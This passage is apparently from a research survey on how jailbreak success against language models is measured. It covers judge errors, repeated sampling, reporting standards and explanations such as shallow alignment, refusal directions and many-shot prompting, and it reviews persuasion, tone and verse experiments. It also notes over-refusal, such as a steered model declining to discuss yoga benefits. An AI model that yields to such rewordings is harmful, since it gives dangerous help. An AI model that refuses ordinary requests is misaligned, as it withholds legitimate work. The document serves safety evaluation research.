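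A high agreement figure can hide this failure. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of 900 responses from another model, Gemma 3 12B, as compliant, yet it agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge on 78% of the labels. The reference judge had labeled 72% of the responses as refusals, which are easy to agree on. Excluding the three smallest judges reduces the ratio between the highest and lowest compliance rates on the Qwen responses from 25 to about 2. Even the larger judges may undercount compliant responses. Human volunteers found compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2% on the two sets, while the reference judge found 16.5% and 14.9% on the same responses. These estimates are rough because the effective sample sizes are only 59 and 33.

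Some disagreements come from the definition of a refusal. If a user asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the reply gives no harmful help, but it isn't a plain refusal either. Bin Safi found that classifying such replies as evasive rather than as refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. That judge's compliance rate barely changed across all the rubric revisions. The way such replies are classified can therefore change a refusal rate considerably without any change in how much harm the model does.

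In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models and found that four widely used judges did little better than chance. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 90% in Gao's test.

The way Schwinn and colleagues selected responses probably explains much of the difference. To save effort, they asked people to label only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful, and they balanced harmful and harmless examples for the accuracy test. This left out the many obvious refusals, which any judge classifies well. The near-chance result therefore applies to a hard subset of responses and doesn't mean that half of all verdicts in an ordinary study are wrong. It is still worrying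 for published attack success rates, because they count flagged responses as successes. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

### One attempt or many

So far each response has counted separately, but a user whose request fails can send it again. The one-try ASR is the success rate with one response per base request. The any-of-K ASR is the share of base requests for which at least one of $K$ responses succeeds.

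Suppose each response to a request has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, and at least one of 392 about 98% of the time, even though the model is equally safe per response regardless of the number of attempts.

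Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues had compared these two kinds of rate. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established method, and concluded that its own was more effective. Its method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, or 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and a judge then ruled on it. The established method got one response per request. If every request had the same chance of success, a chance of about 0.6% per response would be enough to reach 0.89 in 392 tries. The published figures therefore can't show which method is better. A fairer test would have given the established method 392 attempts too, which was feasible because it produces 500 candidate prompts for each request.

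To isolate the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. The one-try rate stayed near 0.2 for all but the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to a small positive value. The average barely changed, but those small chances added up over 49 attempts.

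An average one-try rate is therefore not enough to predict an any-of-K rate. For example, two models could both have a one-try ASR of 10%. With the first, each attempt at any request has a 10% chance of getting harmful help. The second always helps with one request in ten and never helps with the rest. After 50 attempts per request, the first model has an any-of-50 ASR of more than 99%, while the second model's is still 10%.

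Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied how to make the prediction from limited data. The obvious method, which uses each request's observed success rate over 100 attempts as $p$ in the formula for 1,000 attempts, missed the true any-of-1,000 rate by an average of 12 percentage points across three attack methods, two models and two judges. This happens because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero for any number of attempts. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

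Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chances vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The share of requests that still resist after $N$ attempts then falls roughly as a power of $N$. If $\mathrm{ASR}_n$ is the rate already measured with $n$ attempts,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

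where the exponent $b$ comes from fitting the curve to the data. It is small when many requests have chances near zero, so that resistance wears down slowly. For example, if 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and $b$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 92% after 1,000. This approach cut the average error to 1.7 points. It predicts what the judge would report after more attempts, however, so it carries the judge's mistakes along with it.

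Feng and colleagues also found that which of two methods works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than the other after one attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts. A claim that one kind of rewording or disguise works better than another is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number of attempts.

### Resampling the plain request

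Extra attempts may raise the success rate for plain requests as well as transformed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had published. When they sent each request unchanged 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The 31% baseline for plain requests came from only one response per request.

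The 83% result shows that an any-of-50 rate in this range is possible without a jailbreak. A study that allows 50 attempts for a transformed request should therefore also allow 50 for the plain one, because only the difference between the two rates can be due to the transformation. The result does not mean that Llama 2 will give harmful help with 83% of harmful requests, since some of the 160 requests are harmless, the judge was not the one used in the original study, and text generated at such a high temperature is often garbled.

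Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks a fraction $f$ of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that with an error rate of 1% and 50 attempts, a model that never gave harmful help would have a measured ASR of about 40%. With 392 attempts, it would be 98%. A false positive rate that has little effect on a one-attempt test can therefore account for almost all of an any-of-K rate.

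Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this in their human labels. One of their methods sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, and the usual practice is to record a success as soon as the judge flags any response. By that count, it was the most successful method in one of their comparisons, but it became the least successful after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

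### Changing the judge and the attempts in one study

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with the same 50 AdvBench requests, and compared three judges. Averaged over all methods and models, the success rate was 68.3% when judged by a keyword list, 20.0% by a trained classifier and 26.8% by Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric.

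The keyword list gave the highest average success rate, as expected, because it counts every non-refusal as a success. Neither of the other two judges, a classifier and Qwen3-30B, was consistently stricter than the other. For one method that uses fictional scenarios, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3-30B counted 56. A method that translates requests ranked first with the keyword list and the classifier but last with Qwen3-30B. Part of the disagreement may come from how each procedure handled several responses to one request. The keyword list counted a success if any of the responses qualified, while the classifier judged only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model.

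A follow-up test on Vicuna changed the number of attempts each method was given but kept Qwen3-30B as the judge. In the main test, an automated rewording method reached 64% with five parallel searches per request, and the fictional-scenario method reached 32% with a single response. In the follow-up, the rewording method fell to 16% with one search, and the fictional-scenario method rose to 66% with five responses. Because the rewording method lost starting points as well as attempts, the result does not separate the effect of the number of attempts from that of the search structure.

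The study also sent the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times each, at the default temperature of the software that ran it. None of the requests had succeeded under any judge with one attempt, but after 100 attempts the success rate was 100% with the keyword list, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. If each response had a 0.7% chance of success, about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, yet a test that tried each of the 50 requests once would usually find no successes. A model with no successes in such a test may therefore still give harmful help sometimes when asked again.

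These figures come from a small study of older models. With 50 requests, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary. They also had no independent human labels to establish which judge was right when the three disagreed. Two of the eight methods used Qwen3-30B to write or select prompts, which may have favored those methods when the same model judged the results. Still, the differences between judges are large enough that they are hard to attribute to chance.

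### Other settings that differ between studies

Most jailbreak methods have adjustable settings, and a researcher who tries many and publishes the best result has in effect taken many attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested one family of methods on Mistral 7B with 36 combinations of settings. The best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average was 16%. Every request succeeded under at least one combination, and they interpret this 100% rate as the model's total exposure to the method. However, the rate also reflects 36 attempts at each request. Without a run that sends each request 36 times under one fixed combination, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from varying the settings rather than from repeated attempts.

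Temperature affects the refusal rate even with a single attempt. When Bin Safi raised it from 0 to 0.7, the refusal rate for plain requests changed by 2 percentage points on one model and 5 on another. Chouldechova and colleagues sometimes got different responses even at temperature 0, where the model should always select the most probable token. They suspect that low numerical precision and splitting the model across several processors caused the variation.

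The system prompt can affect the measured rate more than temperature does, as Anthropic's elevenfold difference in failure rate for Claude Fable 5.1 showed. Maple and colleagues cite earlier work in which both the system prompt and the chat template affected success rates. The chat template is the fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. A researcher who runs an open model without its usual template may be testing a version that hardly anyone uses.

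Output length can change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the HarmBench developers measured lower success rates when models wrote longer responses. They suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. A length limit can also cut off the harmful part of a response. Bin Safi stopped responses at 700 tokens, and Gao's judges read only the first 512 tokens.

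Commercial providers add filters to their models and often update or withdraw the models without notice. Schwinn and colleagues excluded commercial models from their study because of these unannounced changes, and because sending harmful text for judging frequently led to account suspensions. A suspension partway through a test leaves an incomplete and possibly unrepresentative sample. The same problems arise when the judge is a commercial model, since an update to the judge can change the measured rate of a model that has not changed. This is one reason much of the research on judging uses small open models, whose responses may be easier or harder to judge than those of the leading systems.

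### What a study must report

Several of these papers end with lists of what researchers should disclose. Bin Safi proposes eight items, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a longer list for reproducing results, and Chouldechova and colleagues add that a study must first define what it measures. These recommendations and the settings above suggest that researchers should report at least the following so that others can compare the rate with their own.

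| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Requests | Exact texts, source, method of selection, and the rule that makes each one harmful |
| Model | Exact version, system prompt, template, filters, temperature and output limit |
| Attempts | Number of responses per request, when attempts stop, and how the study chooses among responses |
| Baseline | Results for the plain requests with the same settings and number of attempts |
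| Judge | Exact version, full instructions, threshold, and number of responses given each label |
| Judge errors | True and false positive rates against human labels, separately for each model and transformation |
| Results | One-try ASR, any-of-K ASR and refusal rate, with margins of error |

For research on wording, disguise and length, the rows on the baseline and judge errors matter most. Without a matched baseline, the effect of extra attempts looks like an effect of the transformation. A study that checks its judge only on responses to plain requests can't rule out that the judge makes different mistakes on stories, translations or very long answers.

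Gao also recommends reporting the ASR multiplied by the judge's precision, the same correction that Schwinn and colleagues applied. The product equals $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$, because it keeps only the successes that the judge identified correctly. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, with its recall of 0.974, that is very close to the true rate. For Qwen2.5-7B it would be about a sixth of the true rate, because the correction removes false positives but can't restore successes that the judge missed. If both error rates are known, solving the earlier formula for $\alpha$ corrects for both kinds of mistake:

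$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This correction works for single-attempt rates when the judge's error rates were measured on responses like those in the study. It becomes unstable when the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are close together, as they are when the judge performs near chance.

Researchers can rarely make such corrections to older studies. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the logs from earlier work lacked the necessary detail, and they often could not tell from a paper or its code how the ASR had been calculated. If researchers save every response with its request and attempt number, others can later apply a different judge or recalculate the rate for fewer attempts.

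## Theories of why wording and length should matter

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why a model that refuses a plain request may answer a transformed one. Several could be true of the same model, but each makes a prediction that experiments can test.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and conflicts in safety training | Safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining, and other training goals can pull against it | Models refuse unfamiliar forms less often, provided they can still understand them |
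| Shallow alignment | Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response | Models with deeper refusal training hold up better under the same transformation |
| A refusal direction | A particular pattern of internal activity triggers refusal | Transformations that work weaken the pattern, and restoring it restores refusal |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | The model continues a pattern of compliant answers | Added text lowers refusal only if it has the right content |
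| Diluted attention or unfamiliar length | The request gets lost in a long prompt, or the prompt is longer than those in safety training | Even neutral added text lowers refusal |

Some of the evidence comes from studying models' internal activity. Researchers can change this activity and check whether refusal changes, which tests whether the activity causes refusal. They can also just record the activity while the model reads different prompts, but a pattern found this way may cause the refusal, result from it or merely accompany it. Most of this work uses small open models, because outsiders can't examine the internal activity of commercial ones.

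### Gaps and conflicts in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. A model may learn to read an encoding or an odd format during pretraining without ever seeing a refusal in that form.

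Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives by changing the instructions in a prompt. A set of instructions discouraging refusal led GPT-4 to answer requests it normally declined. When they reversed the instructions, GPT-4 answered none of those requests, so the content of the added text mattered, not just its presence. Their evidence for mismatched generalization was weaker, because they could only infer what the developers' safety data had left out.

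Mismatched generalization applies only if the model understands the transformed request. A weak model should fail to understand an encoded request, while a stronger one may answer it. Attacks could therefore succeed more often as models improve, until safety training also covers transformed requests. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not close the gap between their capabilities and their safety training, and may widen it.

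*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tests whether refusals weaken even when nobody is trying to get around them. An encoder converts a request into a compact set of vectors, which the main model receives in place of the text. The encoder is trained to preserve meaning, without any safety data. Compression cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 37% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 63% to 11% in a Mistral model, but only from 97% to 86% in Llama 2 7B. These results fit mismatched generalization, although compressed vectors differ from ordinary text much more than a reworded sentence does.

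Recordings of a multilingual model's internal activity show a similar split between recognizing harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a signal in the model's middle layers that separated harmful from harmless requests and was shared across languages. The change in activity that accompanied refusal came in later layers and was nearly unrelated to the harm signal. Such a model could recognize harmful requests in a language but refuse them inconsistently. Recognition also varied somewhat, since the harm signal was stronger in English than in any of the Indian languages tested.

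The two failures are hard to separate in practice. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the effect of verse mainly to mismatched generalization and that of stories to competing objectives, but says both probably operate at once. Almost any transformation that succeeds can be explained afterwards by one or the other. A stricter test would take a model whose safety training data are known, add examples of refusing requests written in one new form, and check whether refusal improves more for that form than for others.

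### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Their evidence uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the aligned model gives a possible next token $v$ the probability $P(v)$, and the same model before alignment gives it $Q(v)$, the divergence is

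$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible next words, one of which begins a refusal. If the aligned model gives the refusal word a probability of 99% and the pretrained model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 60% and 55%, it is about 0.005.

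Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each with a prewritten harmful answer, and compared the aligned and pretrained models' predictions at every position in the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

A further experiment shows that the opening controls the rest of the response, which that comparison alone doesn't show. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues fixed its first words as "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when aligned models had to continue from the opening of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful responses rose from almost zero to more than 50% as the opening grew longer.

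One reason for the shallowness may lie in the training signal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that after a few words of refusal, even a pretrained model can predict most of what follows. Training then has little left to correct at later positions. They prove that if the pretrained model gives the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that position, which limits how strongly training can change them, is smaller than

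$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant. With $\epsilon=0.02$ the limit is a fifth of $C$. But the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama models were only around 0.5, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ the limit equals $C$ and no longer restricts anything. They accept that the measurements support only a softer version of their assumption. The probabilities did rise sharply after the opening tokens, as the explanation requires. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal that fades along the response.

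Changing how a model is trained can make refusal extend further into its output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples, which roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens compared with standard preference training. The gain was nearly as large between token positions 20 and 100 as over the whole response. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a request before answering, and the effect of its training is spread across the assessment.

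A model may still represent harm internally even when changes to its output are shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness became easier to detect further into a response. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that the evidence for shallow alignment doesn't prove that post-training affects only style.

Shallow alignment explains why a small change at the start of a response can have large consequences, but one of the other explanations is needed for why rewording a request changes the start. Shallow alignment also predicts that responses will tend to be either full refusals or full answers. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a general theory of text generation, in which sudden switches occur at the few tokens that separate one kind of text from another. Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeated attempts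 raise the success rate, because with enough random samples, a response will sometimes not open with the usual refusal.

### A refusal direction in the model's internal activity

When a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a vector of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a particular combination of these numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a candidate refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

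They then intervened on this direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous. These results are causal evidence that the direction influences refusal, but other factors also contribute. With the direction erased, Llama 2 7B gave harmful help on 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but on only 22.6% with its default one.

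Later work confirms that such directions can control refusal but disputes that there is only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the kinds unrelated to safety. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) selectively reduced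 Gemma-2-9B's refusals in one category by removing a few internal features aligned with that category's direction.

Training may help determine how concentrated the refusal direction is. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) conjectures that the direction forms partly because many training refusals begin with the same token, which pushes the activations the same way each time. If so, repetitive refusals in the training data could produce both shallow alignment and the refusal direction.

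A model's internal structure may also affect which transformations of a harmful request get past its refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models with plain supervised fine-tuning were especially vulnerable to role-play and changes of style. Qwen3-8B resisted both better but remained vulnerable to encoded text. In that model, attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, played little part in refusal. This correlation is only suggestive because it rests on three base models.

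Recognizing harm and refusing appear to be separate in language models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the user's request and a refusal direction from the formatting tokens after it. The researchers then asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

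The first result is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that a refusal direction might promote. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers acknowledged that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words without making the model actually decide to refuse.

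If the harm and refusal signals are separate, a transformation could work by hiding the harm or by suppressing the refusal. *HARC* (2026) found both patterns. A role-play method lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, an automated rewording method lowered only the harm signal, and a method that disguises requests as code lowered both. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found weaker activity along the refusal direction for transformed requests. These findings are correlations, so the weaker signals may not be why the methods succeed. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), poems and distracting instructions tended to lower the harm signal most, but they were not the most successful methods.

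Models can also make the reverse error, treating harmless requests as harmful because they contain alarming words. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations of three open models. The probes then labelled harmless requests from OR-Bench much as they labelled harmful ones. The models may therefore represent alarming vocabulary and harmful aims in similar ways. But the harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the probes could have learned differences in style.

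Nguyen and Lin come closest to a full test of the prediction. Compression reduced activity along the refusal direction, and adding a refusal signal to the compressed request returned the refusal rate to near its original level. However, they derived that signal from the effect of adding a sentence saying that the request violates safety guidelines. The result shows that the model could still refuse, but the signal may have given it a new reason to refuse instead of restoring what compression removed.

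### What the follow-up to the poetry study rules out

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether rewriting harmful requests as verse makes models refuse less. One possible reason for such an effect is that the model doesn't detect that the text is a poem. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tested this explanation on Qwen3-14B with about 1,200 prose requests and their verse versions. For each prompt, they recorded how the model distributed its attention over the text while generating the first 50 tokens of its response, and summarized this in 72 numbers.

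A probe using these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Separate probes predicted whether the response would be safe with only 67% accuracy for prose and 66% for verse, where guessing would give roughly 50%. A failure to distinguish poems from prose is therefore unlikely to explain why verse works on this model. Mismatched generalization remains possible, because a model can detect that a text is a poem without having learned to refuse requests in that form. The model may also have detected the harm despite the weak results of the safety probes, because that information could be outside the attention patterns.

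The format probe may also have detected length, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens it reads, so the average per token tends to fall as a prompt grows. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged the attention within groups of tokens, which adjusts for differences in group size but not for prompt length. A comparison with prose of the same length would show how much of the 98.5% is due to verse rather than length.

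The probes are correlational, but the study also includes a small experiment on 30 pairs of prompts. Adding or removing a single poetic device changed whether the response was safe in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute this to the rhymes displacing alarming words. Swapping explicitly harmful words between the versions changed the outcomes, while swapping more neutral words did not. This suggests that part of the "poetry effect" comes from removing overt cues, so a study of verse should include a plain prose version without those cues.

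### Examples in the prompt or length alone

There are two competing explanations for why long prompts might affect refusal. The first is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A many-shot prompt places many example questions and answers before the real request. If the examples all show an assistant complying with harmful requests, the most likely continuation is another compliant answer.

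Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that this effect grows predictably. If $p_n$ is the probability of a given harmful response after $n$ examples, the average of $-\log p_n$ falls roughly as a power law:

$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ sets the starting level and $\alpha$ the speed of the decline. As an invented example, if $-\log p_n$ were 5 with four examples and $\alpha$ were 0.3, it would be about 1.4 with 256 examples, and the probability of the response would rise from 0.7% to 24%. Harmless tasks followed similar curves, which suggests that both involve the same kind of learning. Further safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$. It therefore took more examples to reach the same probability, but $-\log p_n$ still fell as examples were added.

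Changing the number of examples is a controlled intervention, but each added example also makes the prompt longer, so the power law alone is not enough to tell whether the examples or the length caused the change.

The rival explanation is that length itself weakens refusal. In each attention head, a model converts a relevance score $s_i$ for every token into a share of attention:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

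Attention shares always sum to 1, so padding takes attention away from the request unless the padding's scores are low enough. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with 20 times the weight $e^{s}$ of a padding token. The request gets 29% of the attention with 1,000 tokens of padding and 0.4% with 100,000. If each request token instead has 20,000 times the weight, the request still gets 80% with 100,000 tokens of padding. Padding can therefore dilute attention to the request, but it doesn't have to, because a model can learn to score relevant text much more highly.

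Sorokoletova and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which attention to the unsafe parts of a prompt gradually fell during successful jailbreaks. This correlation doesn't establish that length caused the fall. Length could also matter without diluting attention. If safety training uses mostly short prompts, mismatched generalization would predict fewer refusals for very long ones, because their form is unfamiliar.

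A researcher can separate the explanations by keeping the length fixed and varying the content. If models learn from the examples, compliant answers to harmful questions should lower the refusal rate more than neutral text of the same length, and examples of refusals should raise it. If only length matters, all three kinds of text should have about the same effect. If the added text dilutes the request, the model should also find the request harder to understand. Refusals might then fall while off-topic replies rise, and the attack success rate would increase only if the model loses its tendency to refuse before it loses the ability to answer.

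## Experiments that reword the same request

Several of these explanations predict that a model will refuse less often when a request keeps its aim but changes its words. Testing this requires a rewrite that changes only the words, but most rewrites also add context, move the request into a story or give the model a different task. The experiments below are ordered by how much they change besides the words, from least to most. They date from 2025 and 2026, though SORRY-Bench already included variations in language and format in 2024.

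### Persuasive phrasing

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether phrases that sway people also sway a language model. They used seven principles from the psychology of persuasion: authority, commitment (agreeing to something small first), liking (praise), reciprocity (returning a favor), scarcity (time pressure), social proof (what others do) and unity (a shared identity). For each, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context but without the persuasive element.

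They applied these to two requests that GPT-4o mini tends to decline, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. The team ran 1,000 conversations with each of the 28 resulting prompts. They used a language model to judge whether GPT-4o mini had complied, and checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasive | Drug, control | Drug, persuasive |
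|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
| Average | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |

Across both requests, average compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive prompts. Each persuasive prompt has a matched control, so the persuasive element probably caused the difference within each pair.

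None of the control prompts was meant to persuade, yet compliance with the same question about lidocaine ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across them. For the insult request, GPT-4o mini complied 90.4% of the time under the control for social proof, which told it that few other models had agreed, and 2.1% of the time under the control for unity. Incidental wording therefore changed the rate by more than the average persuasive element did. This is good evidence that wording matters, but it weakens the claim that the seven principles explain why. Meincke and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they phrased each principle and don't rank the principles.

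The study's 28,000 conversations also cover only 14 pairs of prompts, a small sample from which to generalize to other phrasings. With 1,000 conversations per prompt, the margin of error for any one prompt is at most about 3 percentage points. When the team added three more insults and two more substances, in 70,000 conversations, the average effect fell to 28.4 percentage points. In a small pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases, because in the rest the model already complied nearly always or nearly never.

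In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request asked for help making one of six regulated substances from different categories. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type (control or persuasive), for a total of 126,000. Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

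The 16-point rise applies to borderline requests. In a pilot, the team tried many candidate substances and kept only those that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. This left room for an effect in either direction, but the result doesn't show how much persuasion would affect requests that a model almost never answers.

One of the seven principles, commitment, changes more than the phrasing of the request. The model first answers an easier question of the same kind, and its answer stays in the conversation as an example to follow. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. The other six principles raised it by an average of about 12 points.

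The scoring had three levels because newer models often give part of an answer. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the published rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include partial answers. Human raters checked 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73. That is reasonable agreement, but the sample is too small to show whether the judge makes more mistakes on persuasive prompts than on controls.

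The drop from 39 points to 16 may not be progress. Meincke and colleagues attribute it partly to the insult, which was an easier request, and partly to the older model's lack of reasoning. The insult can't explain the drop, since compliance with the lidocaine request alone rose 38 points in the 2025 study. Reasoning may well have helped. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic. They therefore made some of the cues less conspicuous for the newer models. The 16 points measure the effect of persuasion subtle enough to escape notice, and cruder cues might have had no effect or the opposite one.

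### Emotional tone

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, including polite, curious, fearful, flattering, angry and threatening. They sampled 200 requests from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. In one version they inserted each request into fixed sentences, and in the other GPT-4.1 rewrote the whole request in the chosen tone. They tested 16 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Grok 4, at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 labelled every response as ethical or unethical.

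Panda and Rai's headline result is that tone raises the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points. That figure comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 7.0% on plain HarmBench requests to 64.5% on GPT-4.1's rewrites. The success rates they give for each tone across all models are far lower. The 16-model averages below are calculated from their figures.

| Request set | Plain requests, average | GPT-4.1's rewrites, average | Single tones, lowest to highest |
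|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 2.3% to 13.8% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 2.6% to 6.9% |
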